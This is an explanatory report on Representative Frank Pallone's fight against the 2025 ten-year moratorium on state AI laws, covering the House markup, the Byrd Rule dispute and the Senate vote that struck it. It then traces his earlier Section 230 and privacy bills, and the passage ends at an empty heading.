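# Frank Pallone's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

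## Who is Frank Pallone, and what would the moratorium have done?

Frank Pallone Jr. is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from New Jersey. He is the ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees areas including consumer protection and communications. In May 2025, the committee's Republican majority added a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing those laws for ten years. Pallone's amendment to remove it failed, but the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

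Pallone was elected to the House in November 1988, after serving on the Long Branch city council and in the New Jersey Senate, according to his office's *Biography*. He has served on the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 1993, according to the committee's *Meet the Chairman*. He was its ranking member from 2015 to 2018, chaired it from 2019 until the start of 2023, and then became ranking member again. He is likely to return as chair in the next Congress. He became involved in AI policy through the committee, but the achievements his office lists are mostly in health and climate, including the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which he helped write as chair of the health subcommittee.

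House Rule X, reprinted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), gives the committee jurisdiction over consumer protection, interstate commerce generally, the regulation of interstate communications, and much of the law on generating, pricing and transmitting electricity. The rule doesn't list privacy, but the committee has treated it as part of consumer protection. A resolution of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2017) assigned "privacy matters generally" to its consumer protection subcommittee. By the time Pallone became chair, the communications subcommittee was also responsible for privacy and data security. The same members can therefore consider bills on data brokers, chatbots for teenagers and the power supply of data centers.

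### How an AI clause came to be in a budget bill

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Usually Congress writes a national rule that replaces the state rules, but the moratorium on state AI laws included no national rule. In *Policy analysis*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan described the moratorium as a fallback for a Congress without positive rules of its own, and possibly an easier one to defend under principles of federalism. For a state with an AI law, the effect would have been much the same as that of ordinary preemption.

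Republicans put the clause into a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority, without facing a filibuster, and so needs no Democratic votes. Under reconciliation, Congress instructs each committee to save a set amount by changing the laws in its field, and the Energy and Commerce Committee had to find $880 billion over ten years. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, released the text on Sunday 11 May 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). By early Wednesday the committee had approved it, 29 to 24, in a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

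The Byrd Rule lets senators remove provisions with no real budgetary purpose from a reconciliation bill. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, a provision fails the test if it does not change federal spending or revenue, or if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. If the presiding officer rules against a provision, saving it takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. The rule applies only in the Senate, so the House could pass the moratorium without meeting the test. But the drafters plainly had the rule in mind, which is why they put a ban on enforcing state laws in a section about computer upgrades.

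### Section 43201 of the committee text

In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), the section begins by appropriating $500 million to the Department of Commerce, available until September 2035, to modernize federal IT systems with commercial AI and automation. The department could use the money to replace antiquated business systems, adopt AI models and improve cybersecurity, but only within the department.

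The moratorium thus attached a restriction on all fifty states to one department's software budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at the markup that the restriction would "safeguard" the money. As Zweifel-Keegan reconstructed the argument, a patchwork of state laws slows the spread of commercial AI, which makes it harder for the government to modernize with it. Zweifel-Keegan also predicted that critics would call this contrived. The argument is weak, because a state's rules on AI in hiring, for example, do not govern what software a federal department buys.

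The moratorium would have barred states and their political subdivisions, including cities and counties, from enforcing any law or regulation regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. This included laws already in force. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the bans on rent-setting algorithms in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis among the rules that would become unenforceable. States could still have passed new AI laws, but Cantwell thought they were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them.

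The moratorium would have reached widely because its definitions were broad. It defined an AI system as any software, hardware, data system, application or tool that runs even partly on AI, so a hospital scheduling program with one AI component would count. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition covered systems with no AI, such as an old regression formula that scores prospective tenants, as well as language models that rank résumés.

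This second definition would have weakened state privacy laws. Cantwell counted 17 states, including New Jersey, whose laws let consumers opt out of profiling. Profiling usually means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things like a person's finances, health or behavior. Those opt-outs would have become unenforceable, while most of the rest of those privacy laws would have stayed in force.

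A "rule of construction" then set out what would escape the ban. It had four parts:

- (A) laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to help its deployment;
- (B) laws whose primary purpose and effect is to streamline licensing, permits, zoning, procurement or reporting in ways that speed the adoption of AI;
- (C) laws that place no substantive requirement on AI (on its design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability, for instance), unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it equally on non-AI systems that do a comparable job;
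- (D) laws that charge no fee or bond for AI, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Supporters relied on the equal-treatment language in (C). Obernolte told Privacy Daily (*House Republican*, 2025) that state rules on deceptive business practices "would continue to be enforceable" as long as they did not specifically target AI. Zweifel-Keegan complained about "double-negative nested exceptions" but similarly thought a law would probably survive if it treated a harmful outcome the same with or without AI.

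The problem with that reading is that the four parts are joined by "and", where one would expect "or". Taken literally, a law had to meet all four conditions to escape the moratorium, so almost nothing would survive except laws that promote AI. An ordinary fraud statute would fail because promoting AI is not its primary purpose. A court would have good reason to resist this interpretation, since it leaves the language about generally applicable laws with almost no effect. A court might also hold that a general fraud statute does not "regulate" AI in the first place. Still, Obernolte's assurance depended on a judge not taking the "and" literally, and any company facing a state lawsuit would have had a strong incentive to argue for the literal meaning.

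### What changed before the House vote

The House Budget Committee voted down the whole bill on 16 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Republicans revived it within days, and the House passed it by 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025.

By then the moratorium had a new exemption. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, states could still enforce any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the revisions followed consultation with consumer protection groups and addressed the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The exemption followed an "or", so it applied independently, regardless of how a court interpreted the rest.

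The ban now applied to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". The last phrase tied the ban to Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade. It probably exempted very little, because nearly all commercial AI crosses state lines. A system that a state agency built for its own use might have fallen outside the ban, but one that it bought would not have. Cantwell's summary makes about the same distinction, saying that states could regulate their own development of AI but could not enforce laws like Maryland's, which requires agencies to assess the impact of high-risk AI and restricts what they may procure.

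The revision kept the "and". Smaller edits moved the expiry of the $500 million from 2035 to 2034 and deleted "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system. The deletion may not have mattered much, because the separate definition of an AI model still covered software components.

### Two state laws put through the text

The ban clearly covers Colorado's AI Act of 2024. As it stood in mid-2025, the Act was due to require developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, starting in February 2026. The Act regulates AI systems, so the ban applies unless an exception covers it. Its purpose is to protect consumers, not to speed deployment, which rules out (A) and (B). It places a substantive duty on AI systems that no federal law imposes, and it singles out AI instead of treating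 all decision-making tools alike, which rules out (C). Cantwell's summary listed the Act among the laws the provision would block, even after accounting for the exemption for criminal penalties.

On Obernolte's reading of the exceptions, Colorado would have kept its ordinary civil rights law, so a lender that discriminated by means of an algorithm could still have faced a discrimination claim. But for ten years the state would have lost the Act's duty to take care beforehand to prevent such discrimination. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the Act, supported a moratorium, though he preferred one of two to four years.

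New Jersey's deepfake law is a harder case. The governor approved it on 2 April 2025, six weeks before the markup in Pallone's committee. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40*, making, soliciting, sharing or using deceptive audio or visual media to commit or further a crime is a crime of the third degree. Knowingly or recklessly disclosing media made in violation of the law is generally a crime of the fourth degree. Courts can add a fine of up to $30,000 to any prison term. Victims can sue, with or without a conviction, for actual damages (at least $1,000 per violation), punitive damages and legal fees.

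Under the committee's first text, both halves of this law were in doubt. New Jersey would have had a decent argument that the law is generally applicable and treats AI tools like any others, because its definition of deceptive media does not mention AI. The definition covers any realistic depiction of something a person never said or did, if its production was "substantially dependent upon technical means", so a forgery made by hand in an ordinary photo editor qualifies. But for the argument to succeed, a court would have had to accept the generous reading of "and".

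Under the House revision, prosecutors could clearly have kept bringing criminal cases, but victims' lawsuits might still have been blocked. Cantwell thought the provision would block private suits over sexually explicit deepfakes while leaving criminal laws alone, although the summary acknowledged that a court might find Washington State's similar law neutral enough to survive. One could also argue that a victim who sues is not a "State" enforcing anything, but the drafters included "civil liability" in their list of forbidden requirements, which suggests that they meant to block such suits. New Jersey would probably have spent some of the moratorium's ten years litigating the question.

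### Where the idea came from

Hendrix traces the proposal to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, in May 2024. In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state AI proposals, cited Colorado's new Act as a warning, and asked Congress for a "learning period" to find out which problems needed regulation. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) proposed the idea to the Energy and Commerce Committee's working group on data privacy on 3 April 2025, and the committee included it in its bill five weeks later.

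The plan changed between Thierer's 2024 proposal and the House text. Thierer wanted to hold back new federal mandates as well as state ones, and expected carve-outs for fields that states have traditionally run, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. The House text bound only the states and had no such carve-outs. Thierer also defended the plan as a pause on new state enactments that would leave existing laws in force. That description fits his 2024 proposal better than the House text, which would have suspended Colorado's Act.

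The model for the moratorium was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online sales. The act's first term was three years, and Congress made it permanent only in 2016, though Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing the week before the markup that it had been a ten-year moratorium. The comparison is also weak because, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out, a tax on online sales is inextricably a matter of interstate commerce, while state AI rules are less closely tied to it. The 2025 text was also broader, covering nearly every kind of state action rather than one.

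Obernolte brought the idea into the House bill. He had led the House's AI task force, and Guthrie said he was instrumental in drafting the language. At the markup he argued that Congress itself should regulate AI, and said, "No one wants this to go on for ten years." In February 2026 he told the Incompas Policy Summit that the clause began as "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). That may well be how he saw it, but someone attached the clause to a $500 million appropriation and defended it as a budget measure, which suggests a serious attempt to pass it.

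## How did Pallone fight the moratorium, and why did it fail?

Pallone tried to delete the moratorium on state AI laws in committee but lost because every Republican who voted opposed him. The moratorium failed seven weeks later in the Senate, where Republicans also held the majority but several had opposed it from the start. Some of Pallone's arguments came up again in the Senate debate, including from Republicans, but senators and state officials were mainly responsible for defeating the moratorium.

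### The markup of 13 and 14 May 2025

The committee met at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday and finished 26 hours later. It considered the budget text in four parts: energy, environment, communications and health. The moratorium was in the communications part, Subtitle C, alongside a plan to auction radio spectrum that Guthrie expected to raise $88 billion. According to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), an unsigned summary of the session, Pallone's opening remarks on the subtitle were about the auction. He wanted to spend the money on modernizing 911 systems, while Republicans wanted it to help pay for tax cuts.

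Pallone's amendment to remove the ban was the last Democratic amendment to the subtitle. He called the ban an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. Fourteen other Democrats backed the amendment in the debate. Doris Matsui of California pointed to laws in her state against harms that federal law does not clearly protect against. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts asked why anyone expected Congress to regulate AI when it had failed on privacy and children's online safety. Her office published her full remarks in *Trahan Rips GOP Giveaway to Big Tech Billionaires in Reconciliation Package*. Obernolte made the main case for the ban, and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, also spoke against the amendment.

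The committee rejected the amendment 24 to 29, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). The committee has 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so every Democrat voted for it and one Republican missed the vote. The committee then approved the subtitle, 29 to 24. Pallone asked for a break until 9 a.m., but the committee rejected that 24 to 29 as well and moved on to Medicaid early Wednesday morning.

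The IAPP reported that Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also tried to strike the ban before the House floor vote, but the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, blocked the effort.

### Pallone's arguments and the Republican replies

Pallone set out his case more fully in two subcommittee hearings after the markup. He missed the first, on 21 May, because he had spent the night in the Rules Committee arguing against the whole budget bill. Kim Schrier, a Democrat from Washington State, read his statement for him. The transcript of that hearing is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). He spoke in person at the second hearing, on 4 June.

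Critics argued that the moratorium would leave states powerless against harmful algorithms. Obernolte replied that ordinary laws on fraud and deception would still apply, and told critics at the May hearing to "read the freaking bill". Thierer, who testified that day, said civil rights laws would also still apply, and quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's view that existing state laws apply to AI as they do to anything else.

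Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, answered that consumers would then have to rely on slow and costly lawsuits after they had been harmed. Kak described automated systems that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. These examples are slightly awkward because they involve state benefit programs, and Pallone wanted to leave the states in charge. But they show why a later lawsuit may be a poor remedy.

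The law professor Gabriel Weil also doubted Obernolte's generous reading of the exceptions. Weil (2025) concluded in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that neither House version supported the claim that generally applicable laws were exempt. "Powerless" was still an exaggeration, at least after the House added its exemption for criminal penalties.

**The ban would suspend laws already in force.** Pallone's examples were laws requiring companies to disclose their use of AI, laws against election deepfakes, and protections for people when AI is used in health care, education, housing and employment. In the May statement he added the rules that states and cities set for their own purchases of AI.

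Republicans responded mainly by citing the burden of conflicting laws. Obernolte said that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in the first five months of 2025. In a statement a colleague read at the same hearing, Guthrie warned that small firms could face 50 different sets of rules. Trahan agreed that a patchwork of laws was bad for business and consumers.

This argument has some merit, but the thousand figure counts bills, and far fewer laws have been enacted. Inside Global Tech put the number of state AI laws enacted in 2024 and 2025 at "dozens so far", and Kak said that about half of the proposed legislation concerned deepfakes. The number of bills is also a better reason to block new laws than to suspend existing ones, and the House text did both.

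Obernolte also wanted to move early to avoid repeating with AI what had happened with privacy. States that had written privacy laws felt "a creative ownership" of them, he said, and were now the main opponents of a federal privacy standard. Pallone blamed the failure of federal privacy legislation in 2024 on House Republican leaders, who he said had given in to the technology companies. The two explanations are compatible, but Obernolte's is hard to square with the claim that the ban was only a short pause, because if states become attached to their laws, they will want them back when the pause ends.

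**Pallone's best argument was that no federal law was ready to replace the state laws.** On 4 June he said that Republicans wanted to suspend the state laws with "absolutely no national bill ready to go". Guthrie had more or less conceded the point at the markup, where he said Congress needed a national standard: "I'm not saying we have, but we're hopefully going to find a solution."

According to the unsigned markup summary, Obernolte answered that the ban would apply only until Congress passed its own law preempting the states. At the May hearing he said he would love the ban to last "months, not years", and that the ten-year term was meant to get everyone to negotiate.

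The text set no deadline for a federal AI bill, did not require Congress to draft one, and had no clause ending the ban early if one passed. Obernolte was right only in the sense that Congress can always replace its own laws. But an ordinary AI bill would have needed 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and if it failed, the ban would have continued.

The ban might also have made a federal law less likely. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, said at the markup that the ban would ensure further inaction, and Trahan called it a disincentive. They had a good point. AI companies want relief from state laws more than anything else a federal law could give them, and they might accept some federal rules in exchange. If the ban had already given them ten years of relief, they would have had much less reason to bargain. Democrats would have had less to offer the companies, even though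 they would have had more reason to seek a deal.

Pallone also argued against the moratorium using a source Republicans often cited, the 2024 report of Obernolte's bipartisan task force. In his May statement, he pointed out that the report's chapter on preemption described drawbacks as well as benefits, recommended a study, and advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope. Republicans proposed the moratorium before any such study, and it would have covered nearly every automated decision system.

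In his statement, Pallone also asked who would enforce a federal AI law if Congress passed one, given that the Trump administration was firing technical experts and weakening independent commissions. This concern is in some tension with his own call for strong federal legislation, but it helps explain why he wanted states to keep their powers in the meantime.

Pallone argued that the ban would benefit large technology companies, calling it "nothing more than a giant gift to Big Tech" on 4 June. Obernolte replied that the largest companies are the ones that can cope with many different state laws, and that he was trying to protect "two innovators in a garage". Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst had made the same point at the May hearing, saying that big companies have buildings full of lawyers.

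Trahan countered that Meta and Google had long asked for such a provision. The chief executives who testified to Cruz's committee in early May were also friendly to the general idea. Hendrix reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wasn't sure what a ten-year "learning period" meant, but that a single, light-touch federal approach sounded great.

Obernolte was probably right that compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, and Pallone's "nothing more than" was an overstatement. But the moratorium would have protected Google as fully as a startup. If small companies had been the main concern, the drafters could have exempted only them from state laws.

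### The Democrats who partly agreed

Scott Peters, a California Democrat on the committee, voted for Pallone's amendment but did not share all of his objections. Peters said he would support federal preemption on AI, but that a decade was too long to block the states, according to S&P Global (2025). Governor Polis supported a moratorium but wanted a shorter one. His spokesman told the IAPP that a moratorium would give Congress a chance to create "a true 50-state solution".

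Pallone also wanted a federal law, so much of the dispute was about timing. He wanted Congress to write the rules and then decide which state laws to displace, while Obernolte wanted to stop the states first. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told Privacy Daily that Obernolte's approach put "the cart before the horse". A two-year ban, for example, with a fallback if Congress did nothing, might have won over Peters and perhaps a few others, but nobody offered one at the markup.

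### The Byrd Rule challenge

Democrats did not have the votes in the House, but they had a decent procedural case in the Senate. On the first day of the markup, the National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body that serves lawmakers in all 50 states, wrote to the committee that the ban could violate the Byrd Rule. Three weeks later Pallone said that Democrats were pursuing this. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, checks a reconciliation bill for violations before it reaches the floor and hears arguments from both parties. Senators call this the "Byrd bath". (The official transcript has Pallone calling it the "bird bath".)

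It is unclear how much Pallone did himself. *House Panel Divided on 10-Year AI Moratorium* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported that he was "working with the Senate parliamentarian". In the transcript, *AI in the Everyday* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025), he says "we are working to see if we can get" a ruling and credits the effort to "the Democrats". His *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) does not include the remark. The transcript's wording is more plausible because only a senator can raise a Byrd Rule objection on the floor. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had announced the day before that he intended to raise one.

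The objection to the House text was strong. Weil compared the ban with two Democratic proposals that the parliamentarian had advised against in 2021. One would have raised the federal minimum wage, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to substantially affect federal spending and revenue. The other would have given some undocumented immigrants legal status or work permits. In both cases the parliamentarian treated the budgetary effects as incidental to a large change in policy. A ban on state AI laws is much less connected to the federal budget than either proposal. Weil thought it "strains credulity" to call the ban a necessary condition of the $500 million.

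The House text never faced that test in the Senate because Cruz replaced it. On 5 June, the Senate Commerce Committee released a version that dropped the direct ban and instead made a pause on state AI laws a condition of new federal money, as Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* describes. The money was an additional $500 million for BEAD, the $42 billion federal broadband grant program. At the hearing the day before, Pallone had urged the administration to stop delaying BEAD and let states build their networks.

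Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, ruled that Cruz's new version satisfied the Byrd Rule, a decision Inside Global Tech called "a surprise move". Pallone and his allies were probably right about the House text, and Cruz seems to have agreed, since he otherwise had little reason to change it. But their argument only pushed Republicans into writing a version that was harder to remove on procedural grounds.

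Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the new condition was much broader than it looked. They thought a court would probably read it as covering all $42.45 billion of BEAD money, including grants states were already counting on. They also thought it would let AI companies sue to block state laws. Courts had allowed such suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, which limits state regulation of airlines. A state that took the money could therefore have had its AI laws blocked by a company's lawsuit, even if the Commerce Department had never objected to them.

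### How the Senate struck the ban

Once the parliamentarian had approved the ban, removing it from the bill required a majority vote in the Senate. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove it, they needed four Republicans to join them. In *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews counted four Republicans who had vocally opposed the ban from the beginning of the Senate debate.

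One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who did not want to lose her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices and images from unauthorized AI copies. She had said in May that there should be no moratorium until Congress had passed a preemptive law of its own, a position very close to Pallone's third argument. Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans objected to putting broadband grants at risk.

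Cruz tried to win Blackburn over, and at the end of June they agreed on a version that cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted state laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's image or likeness. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a law written to deal with AI will nearly always burden AI more than other things. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quoted an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which concluded that the ELVIS Act itself would probably lose its protection. The release also quoted unions, children's groups and Steve Bannon's *War Room*, a right-wing talk show, all against the deal.

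Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after making it. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate on 1 July, adding that the states had passed the laws Congress had not. She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the ban, with support from Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

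The ban had more support than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it, although he told the Senate that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, the ban's supporters had little to gain by voting for it, because it was about to lose. The opposition of a handful of Republicans was probably decisive.

State officials had made it politically easier for those Republicans to oppose the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side, credits 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. It also describes a June event that Cantwell and Blackburn held with the attorneys general of their two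 states. The release does not mention Pallone, partly because Cantwell was telling her own story. It still seems a fair account of who changed the outcome, since a Republican senator had more reason to listen to Republican governors than to the senior Democrat on a House committee.

Pallone had put the House committee on record and made most of the arguments early, but he won over no Republicans there, perhaps partly because few people were paying attention to the AI clause in a bill about taxes and Medicaid. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill in May but said in June that she had not known the ban was in it and would otherwise have voted no. The bill had passed the House by one vote, so a no from her could have defeated it that day, though Republican leaders might well have found another vote or dropped the clause.

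The House passed the Senate's version, without the ban, by 218 to 214 on 3 July. Every Democrat, including Pallone, voted against it, and Trump signed it the next day. Guthrie still considered the matter open, saying, "Hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end," according to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog.

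## What federal rules has he wanted for data and algorithms?

Pallone had spent years trying to pass national rules of his own. At a hearing in December 2023, he called privacy legislation "the bedrock of any AI regulation" and said it had to cover data minimization and algorithmic accountability. Data minimization means that a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a permitted purpose. Algorithmic accountability means making companies check their algorithms for harm and take responsibility for what they find. *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials on Artificial Intelligence* (Pallone, 2023) contrasts this approach with "notice and consent", which lets a company do nearly anything it discloses in a policy that few people read.

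He argued that companies train many AI systems on data they have collected about the public, so limiting data collection also limits AI. That reasoning makes sense for some of the harms he listed, such as chatbots leaking medical records. Together with accountability rules, data limits could also help with hiring systems that discriminate against women. But a privacy law would do little about the voice-cloning scams, deepfakes and attacks on the electric grid he also listed, because scammers and hackers don't follow privacy rules.

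### Section 230 and recommendation algorithms

Pallone's first major proposal on algorithms concerned social media. Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In March 2021, when Pallone chaired the full committee, two of its subcommittees questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jack Dorsey of Twitter at a hearing called "Disinformation Nation".

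Pallone (2021), in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Tech CEOs on Social Media’s Role*, argued that the companies were not "mere bystanders", because their algorithms promote outrageous posts, which hold people's attention and so bring in advertising money. When a company promotes harmful content, he said, "I question whether existing liability protections should apply." His evidence that the platforms had caused much of the harm was weaker. He cited vaccine hesitancy, the attack on the Capitol on 6 January and a rise of nearly 150 percent in crimes against Asian Americans. These were real problems, but the examples don't show how much recommendation algorithms contributed to them.

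Zuckerberg replied that Facebook had made its services "inhospitable to those who might do harm", according to Axios' *Facebook, Google, Twitter CEOs face House grilling* (2021). Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, thought platforms were already suppressing too much, while Pallone wanted them to do more about harmful posts. Scalise pressed Dorsey about Twitter's treatment of a *New York Post* story on Hunter Biden, and Dorsey called that treatment a "total mistake". Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington State, then the committee's senior Republican, accused the companies of manipulating and harming children, a subject on which the parties later found it easier to agree.

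In October 2021, Pallone and three other Democrats introduced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021), a service would lose its main Section 230 protection for a user's post if three things were true:

- The service made a personalized recommendation of the post, meaning that it used an algorithm relying on information specific to an individual to make the post materially more prominent.
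- It knew or should have known that it was making such a recommendation, or made it recklessly.
- The recommendation materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury to any person.

The bill exempted services with five million or fewer monthly users in at least three of the previous twelve months. It also exempted results that directly answer a user's search, and infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage.

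The law professor Eugene Volokh (2021) told the committee that YouTube could be liable under the bill for recommending a defamatory video. Suppose someone watches several videos about a school board dispute, and YouTube uses that history to recommend a video falsely accusing a local teacher of abuse. Thousands of people see the video through similar recommendations, and the teacher has a breakdown. YouTube is too large for the small-business exemption, and it knowingly personalizes its recommendations. If those recommendations brought in much of the video's audience, YouTube would lose its immunity from liability.

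The teacher would still have to win a defamation case, because the bill removed a defense without creating a new kind of claim. YouTube would keep that defense if viewers had found the video by searching for the teacher's name, or on a list of trending videos that was the same for everyone.

The second condition would almost never protect a platform that runs a personalized feed, because such a platform always knows that it is recommending things. The National Law Review noted the day after the announcement that the bill did not seem to require that the platform knew, or should have known, that the content was false or harmful.

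That omission made the free-speech objection stronger. YouTube can't investigate every accusation in every video, but it can easily stop recommending videos that accuse anyone of anything. An accurate report about a teacher who had abused a pupil would then lose its audience too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that bills of this kind would do "grievous harm" to free expression and entrench the largest companies. The industry group NetChoice warned in *The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Acts of 2021 Act Does Not Achieve* that the bill could upset the balance between free expression and online safety, and SIIA, another industry group, called its standards impossible to implement.

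The sponsors answered that they were targeting the companies' own conduct. Pallone told reporters that designing algorithms to promote extremism and disinformation "is a conscious choice", according to The Washington Times (2021). The computer scientist Hany Farid supported the bill in the Counter Extremism Project's *CEP Statement On Section 230 Reform And The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms*, which described it as a narrow amendment. The bill's exemptions partly support that description. But the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Amboy Guardian's *E&C Leaders Announce Legislation to Reform Section 230* (2021), described a platform that "Knowingly or Recklessly Promotes Harmful Content", and the bill had no such limit. Including that limit would have given the sponsors a much better answer to the over-removal objection.

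The bill went to the communications subcommittee and did not advance, according to LegiScan's *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021). Pallone chaired the full committee, and his cosponsor Mike Doyle chaired that subcommittee, so Republicans could not have kept it off the agenda. The sponsors either lacked the votes or had other priorities.

In May 2024, Pallone and McMorris Rodgers, by then the committee's chair, released a more drastic proposal, a draft that would have ended Section 230 entirely on 31 December 2025. They wanted the deadline to force technology companies to help Congress write a replacement. The draft had none of the 2021 bill's exemptions, so if Congress had missed the deadline, small hobby forums would have lost their protection along with Facebook.

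A year later, Obernolte made a similar argument for the moratorium on state AI laws, saying that a ten-year ban would get everyone to negotiate. But Pallone's draft put pressure on the companies by threatening to remove a protection, whereas the moratorium would have given them one before any negotiation. Congress did not pass the draft, and Section 230 is still in force.

### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

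The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to what Pallone described in December 2023. He introduced it in June 2022, with McMorris Rodgers as a cosponsor. It had a general data minimization rule and three provisions on discrimination and algorithms.

The civil rights rule would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate in access to goods or services by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. It would have covered goods and services generally, including those sold online, while existing federal civil rights laws cover particular fields, such as housing, credit and employment.

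The bill would also have required the largest holders of data to produce a yearly algorithm impact assessment for any algorithm that posed a consequential risk of harm. Companies would have had to describe the algorithm's purpose, training data and outputs, and document the harms it might cause and the steps taken to reduce them. They would have had to address harms to minors, unequal access to things like housing, jobs and credit, and disparate effects by race or sex.

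Developers of algorithms meant to help make consequential decisions would also have had to complete a separate design evaluation before releasing them. They would have examined the algorithm's design and inputs, including the training data, to reduce the risk of harm. A firm selling software to score prospective tenants, for example, would have had to check whether its training data reflected past discrimination by landlords. Companies would have had to send both kinds of document to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but could have chosen whether to publish a summary.

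The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022, with California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán opposed. Pallone submitted the committee's report, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), which recommended that the House pass the bill. That September, Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said the bill did not guarantee Californians the same protections as their state's law, and the House never voted on it. In the Senate, Cantwell, then chair of the Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak. Democrats controlled both chambers, so Pallone's own party was largely responsible for stopping his most successful privacy bill.

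McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell then negotiated a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, and released it in April 2024. It kept the civil rights rule and the reviews of algorithms, and added a right to opt out of having an algorithm make certain important decisions. Pallone called the draft strong but wanted better protection for children's privacy.

In June, however, a revised draft dropped the civil rights and algorithm provisions to try to win over Republicans. Civil rights groups objected, and Republican leaders still opposed the bill. The committee canceled its markup on 27 June, shortly before it was due to start. Pallone praised McMorris Rodgers and accused the Republican leaders of siding with the technology companies, as he did again during the fight over the moratorium.

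Pallone kept pursuing a privacy law without the algorithm provisions. An amendment filed under his name in September 2024 contained a full privacy law (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). Its section headings include data minimization, data brokers and enforcement by states, but none mentions civil rights or algorithms. Nine months after he called algorithmic accountability part of the "bedrock", he was apparently willing to pass a privacy law without most of it. That was probably a reasonable compromise, since data minimization would have been useful by itself.

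### Was his opposition to the moratorium consistent with these bills?

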